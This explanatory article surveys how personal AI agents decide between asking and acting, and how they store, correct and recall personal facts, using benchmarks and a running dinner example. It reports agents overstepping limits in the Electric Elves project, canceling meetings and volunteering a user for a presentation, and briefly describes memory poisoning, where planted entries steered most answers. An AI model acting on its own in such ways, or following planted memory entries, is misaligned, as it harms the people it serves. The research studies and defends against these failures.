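Common training methods don't encourage this kind of uncertainty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that rating one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions, presumably because a question looks less helpful than an answer.

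*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method meant to add the missing calculation when the model is in use. REVOIR has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates asking a question, hearing the answer and acting on it, and compares the result with acting straight away. In a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked, so more questions do not necessarily produce better results.

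REVOIR also allows for the user correcting the agent after it acts. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a low penalty for corrections in a question-answering test, REVOIR often rated asking no better than acting and being corrected. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt to this, and generally asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. A language model played the user in these experiments, so they don't show how much real people mind correcting an agent.

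### Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what can go wrong when such decisions affect real meetings. A team of agents called Electric Elves served about ten people in the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California around the clock from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It could tell colleagues that its user was running late, reschedule meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch.

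The first version borrowed its method from the Calendar Apprentice. Friday recorded what its user chose in various situations, and whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. From these answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. But if the user didn't reply to a question, Friday waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but it also led to what they call "dramatic failures":

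- Tambe's agent canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's agent canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Some of these mistakes come from ignoring L. Wrongly canceling on a director is much worse than wrongly postponing a chat, but the learned rules did not account for how bad each mistake would be. The simple threshold would not have prevented all of them, because it relies on the user answering. It also treats each action separately, so 50 small delays could each pass the test but together infuriate everyone else in the meeting.

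The remedy was to plan a sequence of steps instead of choosing once between asking and acting. Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and only then decide. To choose a sequence, it used a Markov decision process, a model that assigns values to situations and actions and finds the plan with the best expected total. The values reflected colleagues' waiting time, the disruption from each postponement and the likelihood that the user would turn up. A message to the user's phone carried a larger penalty than a box on the user's office screen. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, which effectively banned it.

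Users could add their own bans, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Users could also require Friday to ask in certain circumstances. For example, a user might require it to ask whenever they were in their office, because they knew they would always answer there.

The agent needed a plan for when its user didn't answer, because always deferring to the user can do far more harm than never asking. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model's estimated values were 14.8 for deciding immediately, 41.9 for asking and then deciding if no answer came, and −277 for asking and waiting forever.

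The chance that the principal won't answer also changes the threshold for the dinner. Suppose she answers only half the time, and waiting for an answer that never comes leaves her worse off by 2 because the restaurant fills up. If the agent would go ahead after hearing nothing, the threshold for acting immediately falls from 0.95 to 0.8. If it has permission, the agent could instead do what the Elves did and gain time by warning Sam that she may be late.

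When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting in their model, Friday asked most often at intermediate values, so higher stakes did not always lead to more questions. The agent can move a meeting without asking when the penalty is low, because a mistake does little harm. When the penalty is high, it can be fairly sure without asking that it shouldn't move the meeting.

Over the seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or canceled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays themselves. After the change of method, they never repeated the four failures, and their remaining mistakes were typically about as minor as asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the designers were among the users and nobody ran the two versions side by side.

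The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting. *Electric Elves*, a 2008 retrospective, says the team set out to study coordination among agents and did not anticipate the problems it met with autonomy, privacy and social norms.

### Facts the agent doesn't know it lacks

The main objection to the threshold is that p may be badly wrong. An agent can allow for uncertainty about the tickets only if it has considered that there might be tickets. If it has never come across the family's rule about changing plans by phone, it might put p at 0.98 and text Sam. If the principal wants only 90% of the actions to which the agent gives 0.98, her average loss from acting is 2 instead of the 0.4 the agent expects, and she would have been better off if the agent had asked.

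Calculating the value of a question doesn't solve this problem. REVOIR calculates that value from the interpretations its language model has generated, so a possibility the model misses can't make any question more valuable. An agent is therefore least likely to ask about the possibilities it has overlooked, which is where it most needs its principal's input.

*π-Bench* (2026) tests how often agents miss what a request leaves out. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a law trainee and a pharmacist. Each user works with the agent through 20 sessions that share the same files. Each task starts with a short request and has several hidden requirements, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session. The agent can meet a requirement unprompted or ask a specific question about it, but vague questions such as "anything else?" don't count. If the agent does neither, the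 user eventually supplies the requirement.

| Model | Met unprompted | Asked about | Left for the user to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 8% | 47% |

The other four models fell within these ranges. Of the requirements they didn't meet unprompted, the nine models asked about only 15% to 29%. Asking so few questions is not a failing in itself, because most of the tasks produce documents that a user can correct. L is therefore small, and the threshold favors trying something first. It is more worrying that the user had to supply between a quarter and a half of the requirements, because a real principal might not notice what was missing until the agent had sent the message.

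In tasks that involved organizing and handing over legal matters, agents passed 84.1% of the checks on the finished work but met or asked about only 38.1% of the hidden requirements. They could usually draft the document, but left the user to point out missing materials and unfinished steps.

In *π-Bench*, removing earlier sessions from linked tasks lowered the share of requirements that three models met or asked about by 9.5 points on average, but lowered the quality of the finished work by only 2.5 points. The models date from early 2026 and newer ones may notice more requirements, but the benchmark would still score a lucky guess the same as a good question.

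### Rules, track records and drafts

One reply to the objection is to stop relying on p for irreversible actions. A rule such as "never cancel a dinner without asking" works even if the agent is overconfident, and software can enforce it. But such rules can cover many harmless actions. Sending an email is irreversible, for example. If an agent sends 20 emails a day and is right about 99% of them, the expected loss from mistakes is 0.01 × 20 × 20 = 4 a day at L = 20, compared with a loss of 20 from asking about every email. The rule is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 5% of the time. So asking first is a good rule for canceling dinners, but probably not for confirming dentist appointments.

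Another reply is to check p, the agent's probability that the principal wants an action, against its record of what she wanted in the past. An agent is well calibrated if, among the actions to which it gives a probability of 0.95, the principal wants about 95% of them. If she wants only 90% of the actions it rates at 0.98, the developer can have it treat 0.98 as 0.90, and it will start asking again before taking those actions.

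Checking an agent's calibration at high confidence thresholds takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, an agent must make 59 similar decisions in a row without a mistake. A principal may have 59 meetings to confirm in a few months, but she is unlikely to have 59 dinners with a brother she has promised not to let down. Pooling many users' records would provide more cases, but it would mostly test predictions that are right for everyone. A good overall record is also weak evidence that the agent will be right on the unusual occasion when a fact it doesn't know matters. Tambe's agent, for example, may well have been right about most meetings before it canceled the one with the director.

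Drafts for approval deal with the objection more directly, because the agent doesn't have to know what it is missing. If it shows the principal a text to Sam proposing 8:00, she may remember the show, or that her family would expect a call. The question "Shall I move dinner?" might not remind her of either. LookOut similarly filled in appointments that the user could edit before saving.

A draft helps only if she reads it carefully. If the agent has a 90% chance of being right (p = 0.9) and a mistake is 20 times as bad as the trouble of showing her a draft (L = 20), showing the draft is better than acting only if she catches more than half of the bad ones. She might do that with a two-line message to Sam but not with the fifteenth draft of the afternoon. Drafts also can't help when she is unreachable, so the agent still needs to know what to do if she doesn't reply.

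For Thursday's dinner, a draft seems the best of these replies. It takes her little longer to read than a question, and it lets her catch a mistake the agent couldn't have foreseen. Fixed rules are better for the few actions that would be disastrous to get wrong, such as deleting an inbox. Calibration is most useful for frequent, routine actions, where the agent can build a record and then stop asking.

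### The burden of repeated questions

Rules and drafts both take up the principal's attention, and an agent that doesn't learn from her answers will keep needing more of it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn how a person wants them to help, including when to ask for information, when to seek confirmation and when to go ahead alone.

Four simulated users were based on anonymized characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user had 14 preferences about the agent's behavior, with separate settings for work and personal life, and went through 99 sessions with the agent over a simulated four months. The users showed what they wanted only by reacting to what the agent did. Afterward, the agent had to choose the right setting for each preference.

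| What the agent had to go on | Right setting chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory of earlier sessions | 49.6% |
| Searches of stored records (three systems) | About 50% |
| A file of notes, read in full each time | 59.2% |
| The correct setting, stated outright | 96% to 100% |

The agents could choose the right setting when shown it, but they learned little from months of reactions. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder at work. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only the file of notes showed it to the model before the next such decision. With the other three, the agent chose to contact the user unprompted more often than the user wanted.

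When a user wanted different things at work and in personal life, agents with the file of notes got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. They often applied a preference from one setting to the other. Agents with the file did better when an event changed a user's preference, choosing correctly both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents with no memory.

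These agents don't know c, which they need to set the threshold. At L = 20, an agent should act without asking only above 0.99 confidence if its principal hardly minds confirming things (c = 0.2), but above 0.8 if its principal hates interruptions (c = 4). The same person may hardly mind confirming messages to family but hate being interrupted about meetings at work.

Agents can ask too few questions as well as too many. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions, even when told that the user wanted them to gather information through a series of questions. Some questions are also more annoying than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes every question, with an added penalty if it is hard to read and another if the answer is unlikely to be useful. By that measure, a long question about something the user has already explained is among the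 worst an agent can ask.

An agent can often ask one question about a rule instead of many about single cases. Suppose it is 97% sure that its principal wants dinners with Sam moved to 8:00 whenever a call runs late. For one dinner, the expected loss from acting is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, less than the loss of 1 from asking, so it should go ahead. If ten such dinners are coming up and Sam is too polite to complain about a late start, the same mistake could repeat unnoticed, for an expected loss of 6. Asking once about all ten has a loss of only 1, so the agent should ask. If the principal would notice the first mistake and correct it, the agent can go ahead without asking, as long as it remembers the correction.

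## Profiles, memories and other ways to hold personal facts

An agent needs somewhere to keep its principal's corrections, because a language model starts each task with only its training and the text the surrounding software gives it. Developers therefore have to decide which personal facts to store, in what form, and which to give the model for each task.

An agent can hold personal facts in five main ways, and many products combine several. We can test each one with the four facts that decided how to handle Thursday's dinner: Sam is the principal's brother, the principal usually cancels when work runs late, she promised Sam she wouldn't cancel again, and her family changes plans by phone.

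### A written profile

A profile is a short summary of facts about a principal that is included in the model's input for every task. The principal can write it herself, as with ChatGPT's custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. A model can also write the profile from her records. Xu and colleagues survey methods that revise such a summary after each round of interaction.

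Profiles suit relationships and norms, since "Sam is my brother" and "we call, we don't text" each take one line and stay true for years. The principal can also list habits she wants to break, since a record of her behavior wouldn't show that she wants to break them. But a profile she writes contains only what she thinks to include. She is unlikely to add a promise she made to Sam in passing, or to remove it once he has released her from it. The profile goes out of date unless somebody rewrites it. She can, however, read all of it in a minute and correct a mistake by typing over it.

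Agents can fail at tasks even with a complete and accurate profile. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the true preferences of simulated users who wanted help with deliveries, local purchases and travel. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic completed 52.7% and 51.2% of the tasks, and most other companies' models completed fewer than half.

### The whole history

An agent can also skip the summary and give the model the full record, including every message, calendar entry and earlier conversation. This keeps details that a profile would drop, such as the exact words of the promise and what Sam had said just before it. But the model then has to sort the facts by kind itself. A year of records might contain thirty canceled dinners and one promise, with nothing to mark the promise as more important.

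When a fact changes, both the old and new versions stay in the history. They appear in order, so the model can often work out which is current. The principal can correct a mistake by sending a new message, but she can't check what the agent knows about her without reading the whole record.

The main obstacle is length. A model can process only a limited number of tokens, or word fragments, and a busy person's mail soon exceeds that limit. Long inputs also make every task more expensive, even one that needs only a single fact.

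### Retrieval from past records

Retrieval means searching stored records for those that resemble the current task and showing only these to the model. The software usually divides the records into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the request the same way and returns the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

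A search for "sort out dinner" would probably find the principal's earlier dinners, so retrieval is good at finding habits. It may miss the promise if her words to Sam were "I won't do this to you again," which don't resemble the request. Norms are harder still to retrieve, because a family that always calls may never have written the rule down. Some systems handle relationships better by storing links between people and things. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HippoRAG 2, which builds a graph of these links and uses it to find related passages. It could follow the links from "dinner" to Sam, and from Sam to the promise.

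Old and new passages both remain in the store, and an outdated one can match the request better than its replacement. The agent can show the principal which passages it used, so she can trace a mistake to its source. But deleting one passage doesn't remove the fact if other passages repeat it.

### A memory the agent edits itself

Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an agent, uses a language model to extract short facts from each conversation. The model then decides whether to use each fact to add to, update or remove what is already stored. Letta, a similar system, has an internal agent that always keeps a small set of core facts in its context and searches a larger archive when needed.

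This approach works well for commitments, because the agent can write "promised Sam not to cancel again" on its own line and delete it when Sam releases her from the promise. The agent can also reduce thirty canceled dinners to one sentence about a habit, but it may discard the evidence. "Cancels dinners when work runs late" leaves out whom she canceled on, which makes the habit look more relevant to Sam than it is. A mistake in one rewrite can also carry over into the next.

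The memory is usually short enough for the principal to read, if the product shows it to her. But it records the agent's interpretation of what she said, and she may need the original message to tell whether that interpretation is right.

### Continuous observation of the screen

An agent can also learn from what its principal does on her computer when she isn't using the agent. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, November 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant with a separate model that monitors screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions. This model records what the user has been doing and what they probably want, and decides whether to offer help. Coco periodically combines these notes into broader statements about the user, links each statement to the notes that support it, and can revise a statement when new evidence comes in.

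The links would help with corrections. A principal who disagreed with "prefers to postpone dinners" could see which evenings it came from. Shao and colleagues recommend that products let people inspect, edit and reset what the system has learned.

Observation captures habits in more detail than any other approach, but it doesn't show which ones the principal endorses. It would record every evening she stays at her desk but miss a promise she made to Sam over the phone. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that keeps adapting may reinforce undesirable patterns or mistake a passing phase for a lasting pattern.

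What an agent learns from behavior can still be more useful than a description. Shao and colleagues tested this with recorded computer sessions and four simulated users who differed in how much help they wanted. They used F1 to score the assistant's decisions about when to offer help. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the assistant offers help most of the times the user wants it and seldom interrupts otherwise. With a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, the average F1 was 0.19 with no personal information, 0.39 with an accurate description of the user, and 0.48 after the system had learned from the user's reactions.

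The gains varied by user. Learning raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.52 for an "automation first" user but left it at 0.39 for a "learning-oriented" user, who wanted help only when stuck. For a "reserved draft" user, F1 was higher with the description (0.32) than with learning (0.21). False alarms rose from 4.7% to 24.9%, which Shao and colleagues describe as a slight increase.

Ten people then used Coco for a week, and its average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On one author's computer, the instructions Coco wrote for itself became more specific. On the second day it treated a visible "TODO" as a cue to help. By the fifth day it helped when the author was filling one in, but not when the author was scrolling. The study had no comparison group, so part of the improvement could have come from people getting used to the assistant. The score also didn't count times when someone wanted help but didn't ask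 for it.

### Three approaches on the same tasks

VitaBench 2.0, from May 2026, directly compares the full history, a self-edited memory and retrieval. It has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences, and 66 tools for shopping, booking and similar tasks. Between each user's requests, the agent receives new conversations and logs of what the user browsed, ordered and reviewed, some of them irrelevant. It has to infer the user's preferences from these records and keep track as some appear, change or lapse.

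Chen and colleagues ran every task four times with each approach. This table shows the average success rate, followed in parentheses by the share of tasks the agent completed on all four tries.

| Model | Full history | Self-edited memory | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 0.503 (0.337) | 0.454 (0.259) | 0.430 (0.299) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with thinking | 0.472 (0.295) | 0.449 (0.255) | 0.430 (0.271) |
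| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without thinking | 0.456 (0.267) | 0.427 (0.207) | 0.424 (0.247) |

No model did better than Claude Opus 4.6 with the full history, yet it succeeded on all four tries for only a third of the tasks. An agent like this could make a good choice for its principal one week and a bad one the next, given the same facts.

Self-edited memory scored higher on average than retrieval for these models, but its scores varied more. This may be because the agent writes somewhat different notes each time, while a fixed search returns the same passages.

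Chen and colleagues' conclusion that most models did worse with a memory than with the full history holds for the strongest models, but self-edited memory helped roughly half of all the models tested, mainly the weaker ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, for example, rose from 0.140 to 0.231, presumably because a weaker model gains more from having less to read.

Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the errors of two DeepSeek models. Most errors were failures to infer or apply the user's preferences, not mistakes with tools. The agents often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user, as an agent with no personal facts would. Stronger models made fewer tool errors but still had trouble with preferences. Success rates also tended to drop over each user's series of requests, as the history grew.

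The newest models in these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are no longer current, so today's agents may do better. The preferences mostly concern food, leisure, shopping and travel, so the results are weak evidence about how agents handle promises or family norms.

### Where other tests agree and conflict

In HEAMS, published in November 2026, Goel and colleagues tested several memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In their full-history version, the model sees the most recent records up to a fixed limit. Their own prototype, MilaMem, keeps records word for word, searches them, and can mark those that newer ones have replaced.

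The first three tests in the table contain questions about earlier conversations, and STALE tests whether the agent recognizes that a fact is out of date.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, 1 million tokens | STALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to a limit | 93.8% | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.8% |
| Mem0 (self-edited) | 81.2% | 71.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Letta (self-edited) | 74.2% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 36.4% |
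| HippoRAG 2 (retrieval) | 89.4% | 71.2% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| MilaMem (retrieval with updates) | 81.6% | 73.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Mem0 and Letta did worst on STALE, which is surprising because rewriting a memory is supposed to keep it current. They may have discarded the dates or wording that would have revealed a change. However, each result comes from a single run, and Goel and colleagues warn that other settings could change the ranking of systems with similar scores.

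In Shao and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval, GPT-5.5 answered 94.4% of the questions correctly from the full history, without a separate memory, compared with 51.0% for the full-history system in HEAMS. The limit on length probably explains most of the gap, since Shao and colleagues report that these conversations fit within their models' limits. The two studies also used different models and scoring, but their scores for Mem0 were close (72.2% and 71.0%). Both found that the full history falls behind when conversations reach a million tokens. At that length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 38.4% of questions correctly on its own and 83.3% with Coco's memory.

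An agent should therefore probably use the full history while it fits in the context window, if the model is strong and the cost is acceptable. Evidence conflicts on what to do once the history no longer fits. In VitaBench, self-edited memory was slightly ahead of retrieval for the best models, but in the HEAMS table, the retrieval system HippoRAG 2 beat both self-edited systems on every test. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A question about a specific fact favors exact records, while choosing a restaurant depends on a pattern across many records, which a summary can state in one line.

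The approaches also differ in how much processing they need and when they need it. On LongMemEval, using the full history took about 127,000 tokens per question, while Mem0 used about 1,800. But Mem0 took more than 13 minutes per question, mostly to store the conversations, compared with under 3 seconds for the full history. A personal agent could store conversations overnight, before its principal needs anything.

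### Facts that matter only together

An agent can find all the relevant facts and still fail to connect them. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on personal memory (facts about the user) together with procedural memory (how to carry out a task). Each of 20 fictional users had 25 sessions with the agent, covering daily life and work. Of the 360 tasks that required the agent to act, 303 needed both kinds of memory.

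One system stored personal facts separately from procedures. It completed about 85% of the required steps and checks when a task needed only facts or only procedures, but 77.9% when a personal fact changed which procedure applied. The family's phone rule is an example of the second case, because the agent has to know both that Sam is family and how the family changes plans.

Qin and colleagues examined three memory systems and found that, as records accumulated, missing evidence went from causing 40.2% of failures in early sessions to 27.1% in late ones. In the other failures, the system found the relevant facts but not the connection between them, or found a competing record that didn't apply. An agent could likewise find both the habit of canceling and the promise to Sam, but miss that she made the promise because of the habit.

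The agent completed 83.9% of the sessions that involved tools when given the correct memory, compared with 21.5% with the full history, 16.1% with retrieval by embeddings, and 26.3% with the built-in memory of Hermes, an open-source agent. This seems to conflict with VitaBench, where models given accurate preferences still failed about half of the tasks. The results may differ because Qin and colleagues also supplied the correct procedures, or because some VitaBench tasks required the agent to find information that no stored preference contained.

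Qin and colleagues then trained a small model to manage the memory, rewarding it for recording each fact correctly and putting it in the right place. Their system completed 40.78% of all sessions, about twice the 20.60% for the built-in memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The training and test data had different users and applications, but Qin and colleagues produced both in the same way, which probably favors their system. Still, the result suggests that developers should pay more attention to how an agent organizes its notes.

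### Choosing what to keep

An agent with limited memory has to leave some things out, and what is best to keep differs from person to person. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob. Alice works on her recipes for months and asks about travel only in passing, while Bob is planning a honeymoon and occasionally wants a recipe. The agent should keep Alice's recipes and Bob's travel plans.

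In and colleagues tested this idea on 20 simulated users, whose conversations covered 17 months on average, with memory limited to 200 entries. After each session, the system stored nothing unless the session was judged to belong to a long-running project. With perfect judgments, the memory systems kept substantially more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly. With real models making the judgments, the best method brought only marginal gains, and two simpler ones did worse than treating every session alike.

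The best method kept a running list of the user's projects. It worked fairly well until the user's pattern changed. When someone finished a long project and began asking only casual questions about the same subject, the model went on assigning the new sessions to the old project.

Skipping whole sessions could also make the agent lose commitments. The principal might mention her promise to Sam while asking a casual question about restaurants, and the agent would lose the promise if it skipped that session. The benchmark by In and colleagues can't detect this kind of loss, because its casual sessions contain no facts that the agent needs later. The advantage of perfect selection also shrank as the limit rose to 500 entries. If it has enough space, an agent could keep the original records and select only what to show the model, though keeping everything creates privacy risks.

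The principal may want to decide what the agent keeps. Goel and colleagues tested instructions such as not to retain health information. Without a filter, MilaMem could later recall up to 100% of the forbidden facts. When a model screened each entry before storage, MilaMem recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but its recall of permitted facts also fell, from 100% to 84.5%.

### How ChatGPT obtains and stores personal context

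ChatGPT combines several of these approaches. According to OpenAI's help page, its memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, was a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. These memories went out of date, and according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, they could contradict one another. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system, built on a method OpenAI had introduced the year before. A background process goes through many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. For example, it can change a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there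 in July 2026.

That suits plans with dates, but a promise like the one to Sam has no end date. The process would need some evidence that Sam had released the principal from the promise, and it couldn't treat silence as evidence.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's internal scores. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, and preference following from 55.3% to 71.3%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives 31.4% as the starting point for preference following, presumably the score for the 2024 version. The improvement is large, but ChatGPT still failed about a quarter of the tests of whether its memory stayed current. HEAMS did not include ChatGPT, so its results can't independently confirm these figures.

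Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and type in corrections. Below an answer, ChatGPT may also list the chats or emails it drew on. OpenAI warns that the summary leaves some things out and that the listed sources may not cover everything that shaped the answer. A principal who finds a mistake therefore can't be sure she has found every copy of it.

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check the summary, files and connected apps. Deleting the chat or the memory leaves the other in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but doesn't delete its source.

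Claude also remembers preferences and past conversations across sessions, and Goel and colleagues list Meta's Muse among the other products with built-in memory.

### When a stored fact is wrong

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (December 2025), the security expert Schneier argued that the accuracy of what an agent knows about people deserves far more attention than it gets. People usually worry more that the agent will reveal what it knows. Security specialists try to protect the confidentiality, availability and integrity of data, where integrity means that the data are correct and nobody has tampered with them. In Schneier's view, the field is good at availability and making progress on confidentiality but has never properly solved integrity. Without integrity, the data that a system keeps confidential and available may be wrong. Schneier complains that current assistants can't distinguish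 who people are now from who they used to be.

How accurate a stored fact must be depends on the threshold for acting without asking. In the dinner example, knowing that the principal had no tickets for a show raised the chance that she wanted an 8:00 start to 0.98, above the 0.95 that the agent needed. If she did have tickets, the chance was only 0.18. Suppose the agent has a record that she has no tickets, with a probability e of being wrong. The chance that she wants 8:00 is then 0.98(1 − e) + 0.18e, or 0.98 − 0.8e. This is above 0.95 only if e is below 0.0375, so the agent can skip the question only if such records are right more than about 96% of the time.

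The principal can correct a wrong fact, but nobody can take back a leaked one. She has to notice the error first, though, and until then the agent may repeat it with every dinner it arranges. Wrong facts therefore seem comparably serious, at least for agents that act without showing her a draft.

Asking an agent what it remembers is an imperfect way to find errors. In HEAMS, agents scored between 65.9% and 84.0% for giving complete and accurate accounts of what they had stored on a topic. Asking an agent to fix an error was much less reliable. Each test introduced a chain of related facts, then asked the agent to change one and forget another. No agent forgot the fact in more than 47% of cases or handled the change correctly in more than 3.66%.

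The figure for changes is so low partly because the test is demanding. The agent had to correct the answers that depended on the changed fact without mentioning the old versions. For example, if the principal says that Sam has moved to Boston, the agent also has to stop assuming that he can come to dinner on an ordinary Friday. This standard is reasonable for an agent that acts on such conclusions.

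The deletion results partly reflect how Goel and colleagues connected the systems to the test software. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the software didn't use that feature. HippoRAG 2 deletes only passages whose exact text it receives. MilaMem, which did best, hides a fact from searches but keeps it in a log. Goel and colleagues also cite another benchmark, Bemula, where no system fully succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests to forget. Some left the information recoverable, while others deleted far more than the user had asked.

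Developers seem to have worked less on this problem than on storing and finding facts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Always-On Agents* after reviewing 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They propose recording where each stored item came from, who may use it, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a binding commitment. These labels would let an agent distinguish the habit of canceling from the promise not to cancel. They also want agents to be able to trace and undo the effects of a bad record, which the reviewed systems can rarely do.

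Other people can also corrupt an agent's memory. When Goel and colleagues planted misleading or malicious entries in MilaMem, 60% of the agent's answers followed them. Screening entries before storage and again before use reduced that share to 11.4%.

Schneier proposes separating personal data from the AI systems that use it. Each person would have a data store that many models could use, and would control who sees which parts and have a log of who has accessed it. The store would have to withstand attempts to alter the data as well as to read it, and be simple enough for people with no security training to use. Schneier has a professional interest in the idea because he works on this kind of technology at a company called Inrupt.

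A separate store would let the principal correct a fact in one authoritative place instead of hunting through chats, files and apps. But the correction would not by itself change what an agent had already inferred from the old fact and written in its own notes. Developers would have to make agents check the store again before acting, or link each inference to its source so that a correction could reach it.

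Schneier also wants the store to be able to prove to others, such as a bank considering a loan, that its data are complete and accurate. That is hard if the principal decides which old facts are obsolete, because the bank may care about the debts she would like to leave out.

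## Using a stored fact at the right moment

An agent can have complete, correct records and still fail to use them when they matter. Suppose a principal has promised not to cancel on Sam again, and her agent has stored the promise. If she asks what she promised him, the agent repeats it word for word. But when she writes only "Sort out dinner," the agent cancels her dinner with Sam without looking up the promise.

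That agent could recall the fact on request, but it didn't use the fact when nobody mentioned it. Psychologists distinguish retrospective memory, which is recall of past information, from prospective memory, which is recalling a stored fact unprompted when it matters. People often fail at the latter too, and *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites 1984 research suggesting that such failures may account for about half of everyday forgetting. Many tests of memory systems consist of direct questions about stored facts, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent would have kept the promise.

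### Why searching for similar records fails

Retrieval works when the stored record and the current request are about the same subject, but the fact that matters can be about a different one. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who left his cello in the trunk of a taxi. Suppose a passenger tells her assistant at the start of a ride that her cello is in the trunk. Half an hour later she writes, "We're here, I'm just paying the driver." The two messages share no important words, and the second is closer in topic to a note about last week's taxi fare, so the search returns that note instead of the message about the cello.

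A more capable model can't fix this by reasoning harder about the records it receives, because the search has already left out the one about the cello. The agent could run a second search for anything the passenger had brought with her, but it would have to decide to do so every time she arrived somewhere.

Designers need to know how common such cases are. In *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) used 48 dialogues that a language model had written without checking them against the search software. The needed record ranked in the bottom half of the conversation in only 17% of one batch and 29% of another. Groff concludes that resemblance is enough most of the time. That seems too generous, because even in the easier dialogues an ordinary search put the needed record among its top five results only 55% of the time. Across all 96 tasks that called for a reminder, the figure was about 43%.

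### TriggerBench

Zhang and colleagues built 1,265 tasks from 488 scenarios. In each task, the user mentions a fact in passing, talks about other things, and then writes something that makes the fact matter. The assistant should bring it up unprompted. The facts include where things are, deadlines, interrupted work, temporary software shortcuts that would be dangerous to release, and the user's own rules, such as never spending more than $50 on a takeout order. The researchers dropped any scenario that a model could solve from the last message alone, so generic advice, such as a reminder to check for belongings, wouldn't be enough.

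Most scenarios come in three versions. In the clean version, the passenger just arrives. In the overloaded version, she also asks whether to buy flowers for her cello teacher. In the control version, the driver has already reminded her about the cello, so the model should not mention it. The table shows how often each model responded correctly.

| Model | Clean | With an added request | Control |
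|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.2 much better at noticing a stored fact but hardly any better at recognizing when it no longer mattered. At high effort, the model gave a needless reminder in 56% of the controls.

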